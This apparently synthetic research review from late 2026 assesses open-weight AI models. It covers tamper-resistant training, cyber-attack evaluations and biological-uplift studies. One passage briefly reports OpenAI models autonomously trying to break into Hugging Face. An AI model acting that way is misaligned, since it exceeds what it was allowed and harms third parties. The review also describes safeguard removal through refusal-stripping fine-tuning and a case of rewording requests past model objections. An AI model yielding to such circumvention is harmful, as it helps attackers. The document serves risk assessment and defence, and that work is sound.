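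Two results from late 2026 change this assessment, in opposite directions. The encouraging one, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), combines the two approaches. The researchers filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting text from some of those documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion parameters, the attacker needed 100,000 tokens after filtering alone, 150,000 when the researchers added a standard unlearning method, and 2.09 million when they used their own method instead. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3-fold in their smallest model to 20-fold in this one, with little loss of general ability.

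Still, 2.09 million tokens is roughly the length of fifteen books, and 0.010 per cent of the model's pretraining data. It is also far below the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood, but the two figures measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to specialist questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested the prediction of medical prose, which a model can probably get better at quickly by learning vocabulary and style.

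*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports a discouraging result for the *Deep Ignorance* models. Different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function, so the researchers could rewrite the filtered model's weights without changing any of its answers. They then ran a short attack of 293 steps. On the questions used in the attack, the filtered model reached 58.5 per cent in its published form and 69.3 per cent in its rewritten form, compared with 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. Rewriting the unfiltered model could also make it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

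How little a model knows about a task at release doesn't determine how fast it can learn it, as an example with just two weights, a and b, shows. Suppose the model outputs a × b × x, where x is either 1 or −1, and an attacker wants it to output x. With a = 0, it always outputs zero, whether b is 1 or 0, so both versions are equally ignorant of the task. But one training step of size 1 takes the version with b = 1 to a = 1 and b = 1, which gives the right answer. Training never changes the version with b = 0, because changing either weight alone makes no difference to the output.

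This weakens the claim that filtering protects a model by removing information, but filtering may still help. The attack was much shorter than the original 10,000 steps. On questions the researchers had held back, the rewritten filtered model still scored 54 per cent against the unfiltered model's 60, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. Rosati and colleagues say that filtering can be useful but can't guarantee slow recovery.

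### The problems that remain

Casper and colleagues list sixteen unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. They fall into five areas:

| Area | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless text |
| Tamper-resistant training | How to make unlearning last; how to teach false beliefs about hazardous procedures without side effects; how to stop a model using harmful material that a user supplies |
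| Testing altered models | How to build a common test; which alterations represent the worst case; how to tell effective attacks from redundant ones; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to keep withheld parts of a model secure; how to make partial access fast enough to compete; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
| Tracing models | How to make a watermark that survives modification; how to work out which model descends from which; how to prove what a developer did in training |

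*TamperBench* is a first step toward a common test of how well safeguards resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach models false beliefs by adding deliberately incorrect biology to the training text, but this often raised their filtered models' scores on the sensitive questions. Tracing a model by its watermark would not prevent an attack, but it could help investigators establish which model an attacker had used. Current watermarks can become undetectable after routine changes such as fine-tuning.

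### Staged release and testing an altered copy

A developer without durable safeguards can still learn more before it publishes the weights. In a staged release, such as Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3, the developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights last. At each stage it can watch for unexpected uses, improve its safeguards or change its plans. It can also let early users fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues suggest leaving the fine-tuning data largely unrestricted in that case, since the purpose is to see what people would do with the open version.

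Early access offers protection only until the weights are released, so a patient attacker can wait. It also shows only how people behave when they know the developer may be watching. Some intermediate arrangements would last longer. A developer could keep a few layers of the model on its own servers, but attackers might reconstruct them, and the constant communication slows the model down. It could encrypt the model so that users depend on the developer to run it, but existing methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of what a leading model has. Özcan and colleagues propose giving the weights of some advanced models only to verified users with approved purposes. Meta tried a loose version of this with the first Llama, but the weights soon leaked.

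A developer can test a model on the assumption that its safeguards will fail. Before release, it removes the refusals from a copy of the model, trains that copy on the dangerous subject and measures what it can do. If the altered copy adds little to what people can already do, it matters much less whether the published safeguards hold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such testing as necessary for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model.

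OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way in 2025 and concluded that releasing it would not add substantially to existing dangers. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI used its own standards, with no outside oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. They also read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The developers of six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Developers may have done more than they reported, and some policies have since improved. Meta, for example, has committed to training its models on dangerous subjects as part of testing.

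The value of the test depends on how hard the developer tries. The developer should train the altered copy on good data and give it the tools a real attacker would use, such as web search, because a model can look up knowledge it lacks. The developer also has to allow for attackers who will have years to improve on its attempt. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend setting warning levels lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, which have other protections.

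### What a developer could truthfully certify

Suppose a developer wants to certify that no modified copy of its model can cause serious harm. Write h(A) for the harm that the copy produced by an attack A could do, and H for the limit. The developer has to show that

h(A) ≤ H for every attack A that someone might carry out.

Testing gives only the largest h(A) among the attacks the developer tried, and an untried attack may produce a larger value. A mathematical proof could cover untried attacks, but no existing method provides one. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a certificate that set no limit on fine-tuning would be false.

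A certificate that covers only attacks within a stated budget is more promising. Safeguards would be good enough for most purposes if removing them cost nearly as much as training a comparable model from scratch, because an attacker who could afford that wouldn't need the published model. Published methods fall far short of this. Glarou and Jaggi's safeguard failed after further training on text equal to 0.010 per cent of the pretraining text, and O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs only up to 0.055 per cent.

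A developer today can truthfully say only that it altered the model in specified ways, with specified data, tools and computing power, and that the most dangerous copy it produced could do no more than models already available on that date. This may be quite reassuring for a model of modest ability. If the altered copy is dangerous, no current safeguard would justify a certificate. Even the limited statement can become outdated, because the weights remain available as attackers find better methods. A law that makes developers answer for derivative models therefore has to specify which attacks they must guard against and how large a budget to assume the attacker has.

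## How much do open-weight models help with cyberattacks?

In tests against simulated targets, the best open-weight models of 2026 can take over a small, weakly defended company network without human help, though not reliably. They trail the best closed models by several months. Researchers can run open and closed models against the same targets and see how far each gets, so cybersecurity tests are the best way so far for a developer to measure how an altered copy of its model differs from the models already available.

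### The UK study of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from June and DeepSeek's V4-Pro from April. AISI gave the models two kinds of test.

Each narrow task tests a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, working out what a compiled program does, or breaking a weak cipher. Of the 70 tasks, 18 suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 need several years' experience, and 8 need an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

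The other test is a "cyber range", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and tries to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. It has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and finally copy out data. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 16 has probably done less than half the work. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

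AISI measured the lag by matching each open-weight model to a closed model that had scored about the same and counting the months between their releases. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

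That range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when released. V4-Pro therefore lagged the frontier by more than seven months on long attacks.

Other measurements give similar figures. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's general abilities matched those of a closed model from December 2025, so it was further behind overall than in hacking. Barry's figure of 6–7 months is for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, which leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

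What a few months are worth depends on how fast the closed models are improving. In February 2026 AISI estimated how long a task, measured by the time a human expert needs, the leading models could complete 80 per cent of the time. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, that length had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, closed models that are m months ahead can handle tasks longer by a factor of

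2^(m / 4.7)

which is 1.8 for a lead of four months and 2.8 for seven. Two closed models from the spring, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend. If progress stays that fast, the same number of months will stand for a bigger difference in ability.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, but that only helps if the weaker model sometimes succeeds.

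AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates the open-weight models, because it made little effort to tune its set-up to them. Refusals hardly affected the results. V4-Pro refused a few narrow tasks, but did them when AISI asked again. A more serious limitation is that nobody defended the simulated network. It had no security software, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore overstate what any of the models could do to a well-run company, although this has little effect on the estimate of the lag, since the closed models had the same advantage. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or had just lost track of a long task.

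### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and announced that the weights would follow by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model together between those dates. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the model's results on the same 32-step network and on ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University.

ExploitBench consists of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is told what each flaw is and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the browser up to "arbitrary code execution", meaning the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The exact ExploitBench scores in this table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

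| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, but the one success shows that it can complete the attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone first gives it access to the network and directs it to attack.

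Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the safeguards around the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. The table therefore compares what the models can do, and the gap in what a criminal could get from them is probably smaller. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes ran only some of their tests, and their overall rating of its cyber ability is based on ExploitBench alone.

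Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and reached a similar view. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none. No publicly tested model, open or closed, had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so only in early 2026. On FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find new flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made some progress but had no confirmed success. Irregular thinks unreliability over long operations now limits open-weight models more than gaps in basic security knowledge do.

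Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier on general tests than on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of an Anthropic model, as Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, has alleged. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so those outputs would have included few examples of them. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open ones. But the evidence is circumstantial, and events in the autumn suggest that any such effect is short-lived.

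### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it published the weights in November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with far more of the training that follows pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from 8 December, compares it with an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with better security than the old one. Faisal (2026) gives the detailed results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*:

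- Doing Life is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, and the model starts inside it. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two.
- In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no password, and the only way in is a website with a deliberate weakness. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished, but did about as well on average.
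- Zero Energy has no planted weakness, and security reviewers found no way to break in. Both models failed in all twelve of their attempts.

AISI acknowledges that the two models could still differ somewhat, since it made so few attempts. It had switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5, but it used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it, and the model never refused. Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, a complete attack on the first network would cost about $140, including the failed attempts. These ranges again had no active defenders, and a real intruder could not count on that many attempts because each failure would risk alerting the victim. AISI did not repeat the exploit-writing test on which Kimi K3 had done so poorly.

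Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the lag has stayed within AISI's earlier estimate. But the open-weight models that arrive after that lag are now much more capable. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber tests. So by November anyone could download a model with roughly the skill at network attacks that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. Moonshot seems to have achieved this by training an existing model further. Another organisation with Kimi K3's weights and enough computing power could in principle have done the same.

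The best closed models have also improved. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat Zero Energy, the range that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 had failed to beat. AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027. They would then threaten even networks whose owners had fixed every weakness they knew of.

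### The lag as preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because it gives defenders with access to closed models a head start. Whether the lag is long enough depends on how quickly fixes reach the machines that need them.

Suppose that defenders get a new closed model on its first day, and that it takes them 60 days to find flaws with it and publish the fixes. After that, half of the machines that are still unprotected install the fixes in every period of h days. If an equally capable open-weight model arrives after L days, the share of machines still exposed is

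2^(−(L − 60) / h)

The table uses 30-day months and two invented patching speeds. The faster speed might suit office computers, and the slower one might suit hospital equipment or factory controls.

| Lag | Exposed if half install every 30 days | Exposed if half install every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.4% | 16% |
| 7 months | 3% | 31% |
| 4.5 months | 18% | 56% |
| 4 months | 25% | 63% |

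Shortening the lag from ten months to four, the two ends of AISI's estimates for 2025 and 2026, makes the exposed share about sixty times as large at the faster patching speed. Patching speed matters about as much as the lag. For the slow group with a four-month lag, patching three times as fast would cut the exposed share from 63 to 25 per cent, while three more months of lag would cut it only to 31 per cent.

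Defenders are using the time they have to fix flaws. In early November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Richard Horne, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But somebody still has to install these fixes. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after the GPT-6 results, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet. Many cannot patch that fast, and some old devices will never receive a fix.

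The example is optimistic in other ways. Few defenders get a new closed model on its first day, and even those who do may be slow to use it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox users who had not yet received the fix.

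Defenders can also use open-weight models. In July, OpenAI models tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the world's downloadable models. The Decoder reports that open-weight models helped Hugging Face fight off the attack.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers can already use closed models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was not very skilled, and even edited his CV on a server he was using to launch attacks. He often gave vague instructions and left the model to look for weaknesses and write the code. He told the models that he was doing authorised security testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 objected once and Opus 4.5 nine times, and he got round the objections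 by rewording his requests.

Uren argues that the same man could now manage equally well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a user's own machine. That seems plausible, although nobody has tested it in this case. By the standard of marginal risk, the case suggests that an open-weight model of similar ability would have added little to what he already had. But it would have made him harder to stop, because there would have been no account to close.

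Until the autumn there was little sign of a wider wave of attacks. Epoch AI noted in June that sceptics were pointing to GPT-5.5, which was about as good as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. This was a fair argument against the more alarming predictions about Mythos, but it is weaker evidence about open-weight models, because OpenAI could monitor how people used GPT-5.5 and block some users. As late as 3 November, British officials said that exploitation had not yet risen to match the surge in newly found flaws.

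Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements are compatible, because these attacks did not depend on newly found flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the weaknesses were all familiar and that the hacking tools gave attackers nothing they could not already get. The attacks differed from earlier ones in speed, persistence and cost. The NCSC thought that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. It also said they were noisy and so easy to detect, though later tools might be stealthier. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that some attacks took services offline and others gave the intruders a foothold for later use.

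The attackers relied on "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and return the results so the model can choose its next step. Most of these began as software for legitimate security testing. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to combining such frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", meaning people who resell access to closed models. This is the clearest official statement that open-weight models are used in real attacks, but the NCSC names them as one of two sources and does not say how much each contributes.

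On 5 December the FBI issued a similar warning. It said that since at least October attackers had used AI against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, to streamline several phases of a break-in, from reconnaissance to data theft. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) concentrates on ARTEX, the most prominent of the frameworks, and on how to recognise it in network traffic. The signs it describes identify the framework but not the model behind it. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that another US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said a few days before the FBI's warning that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks.

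There is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but no reliable figure for how often. That doesn't mean such use is rare, because no one else has records of what an attacker does with a private copy. A company that runs a closed model can at least count the abuse it detects.

ARTEX shows how hard it is to withdraw something from the internet. It is a free security-testing program from July, and criminals were abusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and professional testers. People were still choosing the targets and supervising the attacks.

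On the public evidence, none of these attacks meets the usual legal definitions of catastrophe, which start at mass casualties or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage (California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set the figure at $500 million). The NCSC described downtime and intrusions, and the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents. The harm so far consists of many ordinary break-ins that have become cheaper to carry out. A law that covers only single disasters could miss this kind of harm even if the total became very large.

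## How much do open-weight models help with biological weapons?

On the evidence so far, open-weight models help much less with biological weapons than with cyberattacks, but there is less evidence about biological weapons, and most of it comes from closed models. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they use harmless substitutes, such as exam questions, written plans, or laboratory work with a safe virus. Each substitute leaves out part of what a real attacker would have to do.

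### The Llama 2 experiment

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) experimented with Llama 2 to try to predict what a later Llama might do. They recruited 17 people for a hackathon at MIT, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant played a bioterrorist trying to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, and they thought it had only about a 5 per cent chance of spreading today.

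The participants spent one to three hours questioning both Meta's version of the largest Llama 2 and a copy that somebody had fine-tuned, for about $200, to answer anything. They had to state their bad intentions openly so that even Llama 2's weak safeguards would catch the requests. Meta's version could then stand in for a future model with excellent safeguards, which Gopal and colleagues reasoned would refuse anything that could help an attacker.

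Meta's version almost always refused to help, while the altered copy almost always tried to. Even so, no participant collected all the information needed to obtain the virus, but one came close. The altered model invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. The researchers, who knew what to ask and which answers to ignore, could get every key piece of information from it in under an hour.

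The experiment had no group that used only the internet. Participants could search the web alongside both models, so the comparison measured the effect of Meta's safeguards, not how much Llama 2 added to a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They did not claim that the information was unavailable elsewhere, but argued that a model makes it quicker to find and easier to understand, and that this convenience changes what people do. Their argument is plausible, but it gives no estimate of the marginal risk.

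Gopal and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 were arguably not too dangerous to publish, but predicted that later ones would be. They proposed making developers who publish weights liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set level of deaths or damage, even if somebody else had altered the model, and requiring them to insure against it. Premiums would rise with a model's biological ability. Their finding about safeguards has held up well, but evidence from newer models is needed to test their prediction about capability.

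### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to build the most dangerous version of the model that an attacker could produce (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. They also trained it on biology problems and taught it to search the web while solving them.

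OpenAI's own four tests covered practical laboratory know-how, errors in written procedures, experiments that had gone wrong, and the planning of an attack. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied four more. The researchers compared the altered model with o3, then a leading closed model from OpenAI, and with three Chinese open-weight models:

- Against o3, it was one point ahead on one of OpenAI's tests and behind on the other three. On SecureBio's tests the two were about level on average.
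- Against DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, it was generally the strongest, but it had a clear lead over all three on only one of OpenAI's tests. It beat DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's.
- Against human experts, it did well on written questions but still fell short at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It had already judged that o3 fell below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group judged that the altered gpt-oss also fell below it. On most of the tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance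 the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The researchers did not retrain the Chinese models in the same way, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get from those models. This strengthens the conclusion about marginal risk, but it also means nobody knew how dangerous the existing models could become if someone as determined as the researchers retrained them.

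The study also tested training-data filtering on a small scale. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology-related data in the model's pretraining, which made no visible difference to its biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed far more data.

The verdict on gpt-oss depends heavily on o3 being a safe model to compare it with, and o3's test scores were not reassuring. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The model could still be of little help to a novice if answering questions about laboratory work is very different from helping someone do it.

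### Tests of GLM-5.2

The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it, which have both legitimate and harmful applications.

CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer a set of sensitive biological questions. It answered far more of them than American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. So it did refuse some of CAISI's questions, probably because they differed from SaferAI's tasks. Publicly known tricks for getting round refusals often made its answers less detailed. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.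 But CAISI measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, so a detailed but wrong answer would have counted as compliance.

These results are weak evidence of how much GLM-5.2 would help a real person. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The same doubt applies to open-weight models a few months later, but added safeguards work less well on them.

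The Next Web reported that Zhipu had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The later framework by Tse and colleagues, which Zhipu helped write, covers biological threats. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August, citing the danger of hacking.

### Novices at a computer

The best way to find out whether a model helps people is to compare how they do with and without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Ten participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and worked on many written questions, alternating between using AI and not using it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and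 could program. Each typically did one longer task, either with AI or with only the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The models the researchers name, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, are all closed.

AI had a large effect on the novices' accuracy, which rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, novices without it 5 per cent, and experts without it 22 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the scores don't show that AI made the novices as skilled as virologists.

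The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them well. AI made no difference on only one set of problems, a long virology exercise. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start of that exercise, so much of AI's benefit elsewhere may have come from helping people find the right information. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the exercise's instructions.

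About 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, even though they used closed models whose developers could in principle have blocked their requests. For problems like these, the difference in safeguards between open and closed models may therefore have been smaller in practice in 2025 than in theory.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of physical laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models were again closed, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but this time the filters that screen for dangerous content were switched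 off.

Participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in research. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI seemed to help most with keeping cells alive in culture, where 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without, though this gap narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

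Very few people in either group finished, so it is easy to read too much into the main result. The table compares the completion rates with those the researchers assumed when planning the trial and those that biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted.

| Completed the three central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
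| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. It would have had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with a range of 0.7 to 2.35. AI most likely gave a modest benefit. The trial is fairly good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 could not turn ordinary beginners into capable virologists, but weak evidence that it didn't help at all.

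None of the participants in this trial used an open-weight model, but a novice today could probably get at least as much help from a downloaded model as they got in 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, which is newer than any model in the trial. Of the three experiments with human participants, only the smallest, the Llama 2 hackathon, used open-weight models.

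### Why test scores may overstate the danger

Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a sample free of contamination or recognise unhealthy cells. Written tests can't measure it. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video can show techniques that are hard to describe in text. Participants with access to AI also had less confidence in it in the eighth week than in the second.

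Experts write most biology tests and phrase the questions precisely. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed with the cell cultures, and that 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image to it.

The trial also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants carried out separate stages and did not have to combine them into one project. An attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention and then turn a virus into a weapon. A model can advise on these steps, but it cannot supply the materials.

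One reason not to rely too heavily on this gap between tests and practice is that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding people back. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analysed participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They found that the models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. If wrong advice partly explains why the models didn't help more, that obstacle should shrink with each generation. Better advice might still not lead to more completed experiments, and it would take another trial with people to find out.

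The other reason is that inexperience may be a weaker barrier than it seems. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience. The trial gives them some support. Nine of the 153 novices completed the central tasks within eight weeks, five of them without AI. A 6 per cent success rate is low for any one person, but it would still be worrying if many people tried.

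### From uplift in a trial to risk in the world

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the institute's forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a stronger result, a fivefold uplift.

One way to make sense of these numbers is to suppose that a share s of the total risk comes from people whom lack of laboratory skill is holding back, and that AI makes those people u times as likely to succeed. The total risk is then multiplied by

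1 + s × (u − 1)

If s is one quarter, a fivefold uplift doubles the total risk. With the same s, the trial's central estimate of 1.3 would mean an increase of about 8 per cent, and the top of its range, 2.35, an increase of about 34 per cent. The forecasters may not have reasoned like this, and a fivefold uplift would also suggest that AI had become more useful to other kinds of attacker. But the calculation shows that a large effect on novices can mean a smaller effect on total risk, and that even a modest effect might matter when the possible loss is a pandemic.

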